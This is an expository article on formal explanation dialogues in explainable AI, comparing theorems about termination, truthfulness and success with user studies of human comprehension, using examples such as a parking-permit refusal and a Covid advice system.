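# Formal guarantees and human understanding in AI explanation systems

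## What explanation dialogues promise and how understanding is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Many of its methods explain a decision with a single chart or sentence. An explanation dialogue is instead an exchange of questions, answers and objections that continues until the person understands the decision or one side has nothing more to offer. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have written exact rules for such dialogues and proved theorems about them, for example that every dialogue ends or that it reaches its goal. These theorems are about a mathematical model of the person. Other researchers use quizzes, prediction tasks and questionnaires to test what real people can do after an explanation, and a system can have either kind of evidence without the other.

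In an invented example, a city's automated system refuses Maria a residents' parking permit. She asks why, and the system replies that permits go only to residents of zone 4 and that her address is in zone 5. Maria objects that the sign outside her door shows a 4. The system replies that the boundary moved in March and that her side of the street is now in zone 5. Maria says she understands, and the dialogue ends.

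The system is the explainer and Maria is the explainee. Each question, answer, objection or acknowledgement is a move. A protocol is the set of rules for which moves are allowed at each point. For instance, after a "why" question, the system must either give a reason or admit that it has none. Each party also has a knowledge base, a finite set of logical statements representing what it knows or believes. The system's knowledge base contains the new zone map and the permit rule, while Maria's contains her address and the old map. Suppose the permit rule has a second condition, that the car be registered at the applicant's address. Maria meets this condition, so it played no part in the refusal and never came up in the dialogue.

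### How a guarantee is stated

A typical guarantee is a universal statement about a protocol P, a class of explainers and a class M of explainees. The theorem is that every dialogue P allows between any of these explainers and any explainee in M has a certain property. The description of M is the listener model. It specifies what the explainee believes at the start, which inferences the explainee can draw, and how the explainee responds to each explanation.

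A theorem of this form covers dialogues that nobody has yet held, including the worst ones, while an experiment with 200 people can only estimate how often something happens. But the theorem applies only to explainees in M. If its proof requires an explainee who challenges every weak reason, it does not cover Maria when she is tired and lets one pass.

Researchers can also build a model of the listener from observation. *CoAX* (2026) elicits people's reasoning strategies in a first study, models them, checks the model in a second study, and then uses it to simulate how people make decisions when given an explanation. The listener models in the dialogue literature come from logic and philosophical analysis, so researchers still need to check how closely they resemble people.

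The properties that researchers prove rule out different problems. Termination means that every dialogue allowed by the protocol ends after finitely many moves. This rules out a dialogue in which Maria asks "why" about each new reason forever, or one in which the system keeps explaining the zone by the map and the map by the zone. *A Logical Formalisation of a Hypothesis in Weighted Abduction* (2025) studies dialogues in which a user gives feedback on a system's hypotheses, and its simple protocol may never halt. A version with a size bound n always halts, and it provably converges to a given target hypothesis if n is at least the size of that target. Termination alone does not establish how long a dialogue lasts or what the explainee gains from it.

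Freedom from deadlock means that someone always has a legal move until the dialogue reaches its intended end, though that move may be useless. It rules out the case where Maria says she does not follow and the rules let neither side respond. This guarantee needs separate attention because some systems define termination in a way that includes stuck dialogues. *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015), for example, calls a dialogue terminated when no legal move remains, whether it is complete or stuck.

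A guarantee of truthfulness means that every statement the explainer makes belongs to its knowledge base or follows from it. The explainer therefore cannot invent reasons, but it can still omit them, as the system did when it left out the registration rule without telling Maria anything false. The guarantee also does not ensure that the knowledge base is correct, or that it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually drove the output. Faithfulness becomes a serious problem when the reasons come from a simplified copy of a complicated model.

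The success property states that a finished dialogue has reached its formally defined goal, so what it guarantees depends on how that goal is defined. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) surveys earlier systems, including one that requires the list of open issues to be emptied, one that requires an acknowledgement from the explainee and a return acknowledgement from the explainer, and one that requires the party defending the explanation to have a winning strategy. These conditions all concern the formal game, and meeting them does not show whether Maria could tell a neighbour how permits work.

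### From Walton's conditions to an empty store

The idea that an explanation succeeds when it transfers understanding has a source in philosophy. *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton, 2004) distinguishes explanations from arguments by their purpose. An argument gives someone reasons to accept a statement they doubt, while an explanation helps someone understand a statement they already accept, such as that cows can digest grass. For an explanation to succeed, Walton requires the speaker to supply a chain of reasoning that ends in the thing to be explained. The hearer must understand every premise and inference in the chain and come to understand what they previously did not. The speaker must also understand how the hearer sees the matter, which Walton calls the empathy condition.

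Walton wrote that confidence in one's own understanding "can often be highly misleading". He therefore gave understanding a normative meaning and modeled it through commitments, the statements a party has gone on record as accepting. Beliefs are private, but anyone can determine a party's commitments from the earlier moves in the dialogue, which made a formal treatment possible. However, the theory then describes the public record of a conversation, and a person's record can look the same whether or not they have understood the point.

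Walton turned these ideas into a formal system called CE, with rules for opening a dialogue, making moves, judging success and closing. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts that he later added an examination dialogue, in which the explainer questions the explainee to check whether they really understand or only claim to. *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) gave each player a separate knowledge base of explanation schemes, which are stock patterns of how events normally go, such as a meal in a restaurant. A player may request an explanation of a statement only if both players accept it and the requester has no scheme for it. Each explanation must then receive a positive or negative response. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) later derived a protocol from transcripts of human conversation.

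Arioua and Croitoru extended CE and proved that dialogues in the extended system terminate. In their system, the explainer asserts a statement and the explainee may request an explanation. The explainer either attempts one or declares that it cannot explain. The explainee then responds positively, or responds negatively to the whole explanation or to one statement in it. The explainee can then ask about that statement too. Both parties may return to earlier points. A store tracks the statements the explainee has not yet understood. A statement enters the store when the explainee requests an explanation of it and leaves when the explainee responds positively. A dialogue is successful if the store is empty.

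The termination proof requires that every statement has finitely many explanations and that each explanation contains finitely many statements. Since the explainer's knowledge is finite and the rules forbid repeated replies, the tree of moves is finite in both width and depth. Arioua and Croitoru bound the number of steps by O(k^D), where k is both the number of explanations per statement and the number of statements per explanation, and D is the length of the longest chain of explanations below the topic. The dialogue terminates even in the worst case, where the explainee asks about everything, receives an explanation every time and, in their words, "unfortunately understood nothing".

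Success in this system depends on a stronger assumption about the listener. One protocol rule forbids the explainee to take back a declaration of understanding. Arioua and Croitoru justify it by assuming that the explainee is prudent and declares understanding only when sure. They mention the illusion of understanding as an interesting phenomenon but set it aside for simplicity. If the parties break off to argue about a statement in the explanation and the explainer wins, the statement leaves the store of things not understood, so the system counts losing the argument as understanding. Maria's acknowledgements would empty her store, but Arioua and Croitoru concede that an empty store cannot make anyone certain that understanding took place, and they point to examination dialogue as an alternative.

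### Two theorems about success

The Explanation–Question–Response (EQR) dialogue is a recent protocol in this tradition. *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2024) presents one simple set of rules meant to cover persuading, asking and informing without switching between separate dialogue types. The explainer opens with an explanation, the explainee must question or deny it, and the parties alternate from there. A party that concedes and leaves loses, while a rejection before leaving produces a draw. A rule against repeating defeated attacks prevents endless dialogues. In the paper's example, the explainer predicts rain from wind and dark clouds, and the explainee asks how that can be when the sun is shining. The explainer cites the forecast on Channel 717, and the explainee replies that the channel is especially unreliable about weather. If the explainer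 accepts this, the explanation is defeated.

Their first theorem connects such outcomes to P. M. Dung's theory of argumentation, in which arguments can attack one another. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another member and every argument that attacks a member is attacked by some member in return. By this theorem, a terminated EQR dialogue ends in a win or a draw for the explainer if and only if the initial explanation belongs to an admissible set.

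That holds for the listener in the proof. To show that the explainer's winning arguments do not conflict with one another, Castagna and colleagues reason that the explainee would otherwise have raised the conflict. This assumes a listener who raises every available objection. A person who knows less, or is too polite to object, may accept an explanation that this listener would have defeated.

A second theorem, which comes closer to comprehension, states that any EQR dialogue won by the explainer has four desirable properties of explanation, including exhaustivity and "transfer of understanding". The argument for transfer is that the participants agree in advance on an ontology (the state of the world, the language and the logic in use) and so share common knowledge that they can pass on. But this agreement exists before the first move and would exist even in a dialogue that the explainer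 lost, so the exchange itself contributes nothing to this step of the proof. Exhaustivity has a similar limit. It amounts to the explainer having answered every question the explainee raised, so it does not cover what the explainee never asked about, such as car registration in Maria's case. The authors leave user studies to future work.

Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, define understanding itself and prove that conversation can reach it. An explanation in their system is a tree with the claim at the root, hypotheses at the leaves and deduction steps in between. They use justification logic, in which the formula ⟦t⟧F means that an agent uses the evidence t to justify F. The explainee understands an explanation exactly when two things hold:

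- for every hypothesis H in the tree, the explainee has complete evidence t with ⟦t⟧H;
- for every step from premises A₁, …, Aₙ to a conclusion B, the explainee has complete evidence s with ⟦s⟧(A₁ → (… → (Aₙ → B)…)).

Evidence is complete when it contains no placeholder for a missing justification. A mathematician has complete evidence for long proofs, while a primary school pupil has it only for short ones.

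After each explanation, the explainee returns a tree of the same shape as the explanation, with a 1 at each part they understood and a 0 elsewhere. The explainer updates its model of the explainee, then looks for an explanation with the fewest parts that the explainee might be unable to justify, breaking ties by the fewest steps. In the paper's example, a chatbot tells a sick user to drink more water because illness leads to fluid loss. The user returns 1 for being sick, 0 for fluid loss and 0 for drinking water. Explaining fluid loss would take too many steps, so the chatbot instead says that illness makes the user thirsty, so they should drink. The user then returns 1 for every part, and the conversation ends.

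The theorem (Proposition 5.3) states that if the explainer is aware of an explanation of the claim that the explainee understands, then there is a conversation, chosen by these preferences, after which the explainee can justify the claim and all the feedback is 1. This holds because truthful feedback never leads the explainer to discard the suitable explanation, and a claim has only finitely many explanations, so the explainer eventually reaches it. Strictly, the proposition guarantees at least one such conversation, which is weaker than a claim about every conversation. Luo and colleagues seem to intend the stronger claim, since they summarise the result as showing that the conversation terminates in this way.

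The theorem's "if" condition already assumes much of the understanding. By the definition above, an explainee who understands the suitable explanation can justify each of its hypotheses and steps before the conversation starts, and lacks only the connection between them. The theorem shows that the explainer will find this explanation among the others. This is a useful result about search, but it doesn't help when no such explanation exists or when the system does not have it. The proof also assumes that the explainee returns a 1 if and only if they understand, so it doesn't cover people who wrongly believe they understand, which is the same illusion that Arioua and Croitoru set aside.

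### Four ways to measure comprehension

Comprehension, unlike formal success, is what a person can demonstrably do after an explanation. Researchers commonly measure it by quizzing people or asking them to predict the system's output (forward simulation), state the rule in their own words, or rate their own understanding.

A quiz consists of questions about the explanation that have known right answers. Maria might have to say which zone her address belongs to and when the boundary moved. The questions may, however, cover only what the explanation contains. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read explicit information correctly. When an explanation lacked information they needed, they often made up an answer from what it did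 contain, without noticing. Some saw a curve of how the score changes with one feature and took it as evidence of that feature's importance. In a later online study with 316 participants, the researchers therefore measured both whether people understood the information given and whether they could recognise unsupported inferences. Maria would get full marks on a quiz that tested only the former, even if she believed that the zone is the whole rule.

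In forward simulation, a person predicts what the AI will output for a new case. *CoAX* writes the person's estimate as y̌ = h(x, e), where x is the attributes of the case and e is the explanation. An estimate close to the AI's prediction ŷ indicates good understanding. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a related task, counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes an attribute to change the AI's prediction. Suppose a forward simulation test asks Maria about her neighbour across the road, in zone 4, who drives a car registered at his employer's office. She predicts a permit, but the system refuses. This case reveals the gap in her understanding, but twenty cases about locally registered cars would have missed it, so the result depends heavily on which cases are chosen.

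People can also predict well for the wrong reason. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 participants predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series, with highlighted regions as explanations. They made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it. The researchers used artificial data so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge or visual intuition, which had been possible in earlier studies with images. Even so, some participants who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Forward simulation also tests whether someone understands the model, and Xuan and colleagues point out that it does not establish that the person has correctly understood the explanation.

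Asking people to state the rule or reason in their own words identifies these participants, but it may miss people who can apply a rule reliably without being able to put it into words. Fluent answers can also mislead. Maria could repeat the sentence about zone 5 almost word for word, and a generous marker would give her credit. In the study by Baer and colleagues, the abilities to predict and to explain did not always agree, which is a reason to measure both.

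Self-reported understanding is a person's own rating of how well they understood. It is easy to collect and can reveal confusion or frustration that a score misses, but it is a weak measure of comprehension. In exploratory analyses, Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. A user outside the laboratory usually cannot check whether an explanation is correct, and so cannot tell whether their own rating is informative. This matters for the theorems because a positive response in Arioua and Croitoru's system, a concession in EQR and a feedback tree full of 1s are all self-reports when a person supplies them.

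### The inference from proof to comprehension

The theorem shows that, within the protocol, an explainee who fits the listener model reaches the formal goal. A designer who offers it as evidence that people will understand a system must also assume that the system's users resemble the listener model in every respect the proof depends on, and that users who reach the formal goal will understand the system.

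Mathematicians can check the first premise, but checking the second requires evidence about people. The proof shows that this evidence must cover whether people raise the objections open to them, share the assumed background, and say they understand only when they do. If Maria says she understands and then predicts a permit for her neighbour, the second premise is false for her, even though the theorem is still true.

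## Why and why-not dialogues that always find the disagreement

In *Dialogue Explanations for Rule-Based AI Systems*, Xu, Collenette and two colleagues at the University of Manchester (2023) describe a computer system that gives advice by applying written rules to known facts. When a user disagrees with the advice, the user and the system ask each other "why?" and "why not?" until one of them names a fact or rule that only one side has. The researchers proved theorems about this dialogue and then tried it on people. The success property is that every finished dialogue ends by finding such a fact or rule. This formal goal is modest, since the dialogue only has to locate a disagreement, not resolve it.

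### A forerunner for robots

Dennis and Oren (2022) had already developed a dialogue of this kind in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*. It is for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that often control robots. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans. Dennis and Oren simplify this to a small language in which each plan has a priority, a guard (the beliefs that must hold before the plan can run), and an effect (an action, a change in beliefs, or both). The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, picks the applicable plan with the highest priority, and executes it. An execution trace records the beliefs, plan, and action at every time step.

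The program has a trace of what happened, and the person has a trace of what they think should have happened. The dialogue starts from an action on which the traces differ and works backwards through the reasons for it. The reason for an action is a plan, the reason for a plan is the set of beliefs in its guard, and the reason for a belief is a sensor reading or an earlier plan.

In one example, a Mars rover stops at a waypoint. The person asks why it did not drive on at step 17, and the rover asks why it should have. The person names a plan and the beliefs that would trigger it: the rover was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the sampling site, and the terrain was safe. The rover agrees with the first two but replies that the terrain stopped being safe at step 15. When the person asks why, the rover cites a sensor reading, and the dialogue ends because the program has no further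 reasons behind its sensor readings. In another example, the person expects a robot to inspect a wall before some barrels. That dialogue ends when the person says the wall has priority, because the robot's library gives the two plans equal priority.

Dennis and Oren prove that each side's picture of the other stays correct if it starts correct, that an open question always has a possible reply, and that every dialogue ends. Dialogues end because each line of questioning either closes or moves to an earlier time step, and the trace has a first step. A dialogue takes at most on the order of gTk moves, where g is the number of beliefs in a guard, T the number of time steps and k the number of plans.

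Dennis and Oren show that if two traces differ in an action, at least one dialogue ends by identifying a plan, priority or sensor reading behind the difference. The rules also permit long digressions, so Dennis and Oren add a strategy in which each side asks only about points it disputes.

Dennis and Oren ran no user study. The "human" in both examples is a second program, and they chose the two dialogues from a large number of generated ones because the dialogues made intuitive sense. They also assume that both sides apply the language's rules correctly, and they leave cases where people forget a belief or overlook a rule to future work.

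### Facts, rules and proof trees

Xu and colleagues adapted the idea to deduction, the step from known facts to a conclusion. Each party has a set of facts F and a set of rules R. A rule has the form l : A → C, where l is a label, A is a set of conditions and C is the conclusion that follows when all the conditions hold.

A proof tree shows how a party reached a conclusion. The conclusion is at the root, and each node pairs a statement with a label. The label is "initial" for a known fact and "unprovable" for a statement the party cannot derive. A statement derived by a rule has that rule's label, and its node branches to the rule's conditions. Some conditions are negative, such as "has no symptoms", and a party accepts them when it cannot prove the positive statement. This convention, called negation as failure, comes from logic programming languages such as Prolog.

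The chapter's example uses two rules based on Covid-19 restrictions:

- R1: vax(X), ¬symp(X) → mf(X). Someone who is vaccinated and has no symptoms may meet friends.
- R2: ¬tns(X) → symp(X). Someone who does not have taste and smell has symptoms.

Here tns(X) means that X has taste and smell. Both parties have both rules and know that Jack is vaccinated, but only the first party, P1, has the fact tns(jack). P1 therefore cannot prove that Jack has symptoms and concludes that he may meet his friends. The second party, P2, cannot prove that Jack has taste and smell, so it infers by R2 that he has symptoms. R1 then does not apply, and P2 concludes that he may not meet his friends.

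### May Jack meet his friends?

Each party keeps four lists about the other: the statements the other believes, the statements the other does not believe, the other's initial facts, and the other's rules. At the start, the only entry is the disputed conclusion. A party may ask "why?" about a statement that it cannot prove but the other believes, and "why not?" about a statement that it can prove but the other does not believe. Neither party may repeat a question. A party asked "why not?" replies by asking why the other believes the statement, because it failed to prove the statement and so has no derivation to show.

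P2 first asks why Jack may meet his friends. P1 answers with R1, so P2 learns that P1 believes Jack is vaccinated and does not believe he has symptoms. P2 agrees that Jack is vaccinated and therefore cannot ask about that under the dialogue rules. But P2 can prove that Jack has symptoms, and asks why P1 does not believe it. P1 then asks why P2 believes it.

P2 answers with R2, from which P1 learns that P2 does not believe Jack has taste and smell. P1 has tns(jack) among its initial facts, so it announces df(tns(jack), 1, 2), meaning that P1 has this fact and P2 does not. The dialogue ends after six statements, without either party having seen the other's whole tree.

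Before announcing the difference, P1 could have asked why P2 does not believe that Jack has taste and smell. P2 would have had to ask why P1 does believe it. P1 could have replied that it is an initial fact, and P2 would then have announced the same difference. The theorems cover all the routes the protocol allows.

### Why the last statement is true

The first four theorems establish that each party's lists about the other are correct. Every listed initial fact is one of the other party's facts, every listed belief is provable for the other party, every listed disbelief is unprovable for it, and every listed rule is among its rules. The proofs are by induction on the size of the lists. Each legal statement is truthful about the party that makes it, so each update adds a correct entry. As a result, neither party ever has to explain a belief it doesn't hold.

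The dialogue terminates if both parties start with finitely many finite proof trees. They can then ask about only finitely many statements, and since nobody may repeat a question, the "why" questions run out. The number of other moves depends on the number of "why" questions, so those moves run out too.

The last theorem states that someone always has a legal move until one party announces a difference in facts or rules. Since every dialogue also terminates, each one ends with such an announcement. The proof uses a disagreement tree, whose root is the disputed conclusion and whose nodes are statements that one party can prove and the other cannot.

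Each node in this tree is a statement that one party believes and the other does not. If the first party has the statement as an initial fact, or derived it by a rule the other party lacks, the branch stops at a real difference. If both parties have the rule but it worked for only one of them, they must disagree about at least one of its conditions, and that condition becomes a node below. Since the proof trees are finite, every branch eventually stops.

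Jack's disagreement tree has a single branch. At the top, P1 proves by R1 that he may meet friends. Below that, P2 proves by R2 that he has symptoms. At the bottom, P1 has the fact that he has taste and smell. The dialogue moves down this branch one question at a time. The earlier theorems ensure that the final announcement is true, because a party may announce a difference only when its lists show one, and the lists are correct.

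The chapter appears to contain a misprint here. As printed, a party that hears the other use a rule adds that rule to its lists only if it already has it. Neither party could then announce that a rule was missing, and the last theorem would be false. The condition should presumably refer to the rules of the party that used the rule, and the proof works on that reading.

### The listener in the proof

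The theorems rest on three assumptions about both parties, and so about the person:

- Their deductions are finite and complete. A complete deduction covers failures too: if a party cannot prove a statement, it has already settled every condition of every rule that could have produced it.
- They reason correctly from their own facts and rules.
- They share rule labels, so that the same label always stands for the same rule.

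A computer can meet all three for many sets of rules, although some sets contain loops that prevent a complete deduction. People are less likely to meet them. Correct reasoning here includes negation as failure, under which P2 concludes that Jack has symptoms simply because nobody has told P2 that he can taste and smell. A person in P2's position might well say "I don't know", which the protocol does not allow. People also do not label their rules, so someone has to decide whether a user's version of a rule is the same as the system's.

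Even when all the assumptions hold, the difference that ends the dialogue may not be the one that matters to the user. Suppose Maria, from the parking permit example, still trusts the old map and believes that living in zone 4 is enough to get a permit. The system's rule also requires a car registered at the applicant's address. When the system asks why she should get a permit, Maria cites her rule. The system does not have that rule, so it may immediately end the dialogue by correctly announcing this difference.

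But Maria still thinks she lives in zone 4. Her car is registered at her address, so under the system's rule she would still expect a permit. The dialogue has found a real difference, but it does not explain why the system refused her the permit. Xu and colleagues partly anticipate this problem and plan "what-if" dialogues that would explore whether removing a disagreement changes the system's conclusion.

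The system's explanations are faithful by construction, because it answers questions using the same rules and facts that produced its advice. Xu and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, and they hope to extend the method to rules that other software extracts from machine learning models. Faithfulness would then depend on how well the extracted rules match the model.

### From the theory to a menu

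The Covid Advice System, the program that Xu and colleagues tested, differs from the theory in some respects. In its dialogues, one party begins with a single unprovable statement rather than complete deductions, and the program works out further proof trees as needed. The program also shows the user a menu of legal replies. Xu and colleagues explain that the menu keeps the dialogue legal even if the user is unsure of the rules or reasons incorrectly.

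In the paper's example, Harry and Sara want to meet. The user and the system both have a rule that allows this if both people are vaccinated, neither has had an alert from a contact-tracing app, and neither has symptoms. The system does not know that Harry is vaccinated, so it advises against the meeting. The user asks why Harry and Sara may not meet, and the system asks why the user thinks they may. The user selects from the menu that they used a rule, and then which one. The system checks the rule's conditions against its own proof trees, finds that it cannot prove Harry's vaccination, and asks why the user believes it. After the user's next selection, the system reports that it has found a difference.

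The menu guarantees that each reply has a legal form, but a user can still choose a reply that does not match what they believe. The theorems would not cover that dialogue, because they assume that every statement is truthful. The menu of rules also depended on the experiment, in which the researchers gave each participant a set of rules and stored a copy for the system to list. A system has no such copy of an ordinary user's rules.

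### Testing the dialogue on 24 volunteers

The volunteers were staff and students in Manchester's computer science department. Xu and colleagues wrote six scenarios in which the participant and the system had different facts or rules, so that the system reached a conclusion the participant should not reach. Each participant worked through two scenarios, one with the system's proof tree and the other with the dialogue. Four people saw each combination of scenario and format. Participants then rated how easy and how helpful the explanation was on a scale from 0 to 4, and described in their own words how their information differed from the system's.

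The published percentages convert into these counts:

| Scenario | Nodes in the tree | Source of the disagreement | Correct with tree | Correct with dialogue | Helpfulness, tree | Helpfulness, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | System lacks a fact | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 14 | User lacks a fact | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | User lacks a rule | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
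| 4 | 1 | System lacks a rule | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 7 | System lacks a fact | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | Rules differ | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| All | | | 15 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 1.58 | 2.25 |

Overall, 21 of 24 answers were correct after a dialogue and 15 of 24 after a tree. But the dialogues' whole advantage comes from scenarios 1 and 4, where the tree was a single node stating that the conclusion was unprovable, so nobody could have found the difference from it. In the other four scenarios, 14 of 16 answers were correct after a dialogue and 15 of 16 after a tree. This small lead is not evidence that trees are better. With four people per cell, one answer moves a score by 25 percentage points, and any confidence interval is very wide.

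Scenarios 1 and 4 still represent a real need, because people often ask why a system did not reach the conclusion they expected, and an ordinary proof tree cannot explain a missing conclusion. However, the dialogue offered more information as well as a different format. A fairer comparison would have tested it against a printed list of the rules that could have led to the expected conclusion, with the failed conditions marked. In Harry's case, one line of that list would have shown that the system could not prove he was vaccinated. The study therefore does not show whether people benefited from the exchange of questions or only from the extra information.

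The ratings show a similar pattern. In the four scenarios with a real tree, helpfulness averaged 2.19 for dialogues and 2.25 for trees. Dialogues scored higher for ease, at 2.81 against 2.31, and the largest gap in ease among these four was in scenario 3, which had the biggest tree. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that dialogue may help more as trees grow, but they warn that four people are too few for strong conclusions. A tree of 18 nodes is also small compared with the long chains of rules that motivated the work.

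Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the dialogue. Only eight of the 24 had seen a single-node tree, so at least 12 of the other 16 preferred the dialogue to a tree that worked about as well for finding the difference.

### Three wrong answers after a dialogue

In each of scenarios 3, 4 and 5, one participant used the dialogue but did not correctly state the difference. If their dialogues went as the theory describes, the last statement named the difference, and these three people reached the formal goal without the understanding it was meant to bring. Or they may have chosen a wrong reply from the menu, in which case they did not fit the listener model. The chapter does not include the individual dialogues, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules they gave participants imposed a high cognitive load. Computer scientists are used to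 reading such rules, and other users would probably find them harder.

The scoring adds further uncertainty. Xu and colleagues found the free answers harder to classify than they had expected. They accepted very short answers such as "There was a different rule", which do not show that the participant knew which rule. Such an answer is fairly easy to guess, since the difference was always in the facts or in the rules. Another participant realised that they lacked a rule but stated its conditions incorrectly. The chapter places this answer in scenario 2, but it probably belongs to scenario 3, because in scenario 2 the participant lacked a fact and every answer was marked correct. Stricter or more lenient marking would change the scores of a few answers, and the two formats differ by only a few answers.

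The question tests a narrow kind of comprehension, because a participant could answer it by repeating the last line of the dialogue. Xu and colleagues did not test forward simulation, which would have meant asking participants to predict the system's advice about a new person.

The theorem guarantees that, for every finite set of rules that allows complete deductions, no legal dialogue ends in a false difference. No user study could provide this guarantee. If the program and the user's answers meet the assumptions, a developer who learns from a dialogue that the system lacks a fact can rely on that finding and correct the knowledge base.

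### Later tests

Two related papers by the group add no larger test that would settle these questions. *Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems*, a 2022 workshop paper by the same four researchers, reports on the same 24 volunteers. *Explanation through Dialogue for Reasoning Systems* (Xu, 2023) also reports on them and outlines a second stage that would use rules extracted from neural networks, let people ask for explanations even when they agree with the system, and include a new user evaluation. The selected publications on Xu's web page don't include such an evaluation, though the page's latest news item is from November 2023.

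The closest recent test, from another group, is Winikoff (2026), *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, which studies questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?". Like a "why not" question, this form identifies the alternative the person had in mind, so the explainer can leave out reasons that do not bear on it. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why?" lists six goals, beliefs and preferences, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is not in her office. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" needs only two of these, that the agent's own card was available and that the agent prefers to use it.

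Winikoff found some evidence that participants preferred these shorter answers and that the answers raised trust and self-reported understanding. However, explanations had no clear benefit over no explanation, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation but had no group without one, so their study could not have detected whether explanations did worse than none.

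## Argument dialogues proved to end in understanding

The dialogues of Xu and colleagues end when one party names a fact or rule that only one side has. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) go further and prove that every finished dialogue in their system, DR-Arg, leaves the explainee understanding the explainer's decision. The paper, published at the 2024 KR conference on knowledge representation, also reports a user study in which people who used the dialogue did far better on a quiz than people who read a single explanation. The study did not test the theorem's assumption about what listeners do with an explanation.

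### Explaining by correcting the listener's model

DR-Arg extends model reconciliation, a method from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) noted that earlier planners justified a plan using their own model of the task. The researchers called this a soliloquy, because a person with a different model may still find the plan odd. They argued that the explainer should correct the person's model until the plan makes sense in it.

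The example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To take a block to another place, the robot plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the toppling sees the tucking as a wasted step. The robot explains its plan with a single correction, that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the person's model includes this, the robot's plan is optimal in that model.

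The robot has a model M<sup>R</sup> of the task, and the person has a model M<sup>H</sup> of the same task. The robot's plan, π*, is optimal in M<sup>R</sup>. An explanation is a set of changes, each consistent with M<sup>R</sup>, that turns M<sup>H</sup> into a corrected model M̂. The explanation is complete if π* is also optimal in M̂. The robot could always send every difference between the two models, but that list may be long, so Chakraborti and colleagues search for the smallest complete explanation.

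The guarantees of model reconciliation assume that the robot has the person's model, written in the same formal language as its own, and that the person can find an optimal plan as well as the planner can. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), tested the method on people because nobody knew whether its guarantees held for them. In one experiment, 27 participants acted as commanders of a search-and-rescue robot and judged whether its routes were optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which came as corrections to their map.

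Participants who asked for an explanation were mostly right. However, after a complete explanation the right answer was always "optimal", so someone who just trusted the robot would also have scored well. About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the route was already optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to people not being optimal planners. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* adds that there can be several smallest explanations, which users value differently even though the theory treats them as equivalent.

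In this approach, the explainer has access to the person's model and gives a single explanation, to which the person cannot reply. Vasileiou and colleagues wanted to drop both of these features.

### The four moves

In DR-Arg, the explainer has a knowledge base KB<sub>R</sub> and the explainee has a knowledge base KB<sub>E</sub>, and neither can see the other's. KB<sub>E</sub> contains what the explainee thinks the explainer knows, not the explainee's own opinions, and it may be empty.

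An argument is a pair ⟨Γ, φ⟩, where Γ is a consistent set of premises that entails the claim φ, meaning that φ must be true if all the premises are. Every premise must be needed for the entailment. Two arguments are counterarguments to each other if their premises cannot all be true together. Each party's statements go into a public record called a commitment store.

The explainee opens by querying a decision that KB<sub>R</sub> entails and KB<sub>E</sub> does not. After that the parties take turns, and these rules govern the moves:

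| Move | Party | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| query(γ) | Explainee | γ is a premise of an argument the explainer has given, the explainee has not queried it before, and KB<sub>E</sub> does not entail it |
| support(γ) | Explainer | The explainee has just queried γ, and the explainer has a new argument for it |
| refute(γ) | Either | γ is a premise or claim of the other party's argument, and the party has a new counterargument, for which it may also use the other's recorded statements |
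| understand | Either | The party has no other legal move |

The dialogue ends when the explainee plays "understand". Vasileiou and colleagues chose this word over "agree" because the explainee only has to see how the explainer reasons. Under the rules, though, the explainee must refute if it can and otherwise query if it can, so it plays "understand" only when it has no objections or questions left.

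### A dialogue in nine moves

The paper's example uses letters in place of real statements:

- KB<sub>R</sub> = {a, b, a∧b→c, d, d→¬e, f, f→d}
- KB<sub>E</sub> = {e, e→¬c, g, g∧a→¬f}

The decision to be explained is c. The explainer derives it from a and b, while the explainee's base entails ¬c because of e.

| | Party | Move | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explainee | query c | |
| 2 | Explainer | support c | a, b and a∧b→c, so c |
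| 3 | Explainee | refute c | e and e→¬c, so ¬c |
| 4 | Explainer | refute e | d and d→¬e, so ¬e |
| 5 | Explainee | query d | |
| 6 | Explainer | support d | f and f→d, so d |
| 7 | Explainee | refute f | g, a and g∧a→¬f, so ¬f |
| 8 | Explainer | understand | |
| 9 | Explainee | understand | |

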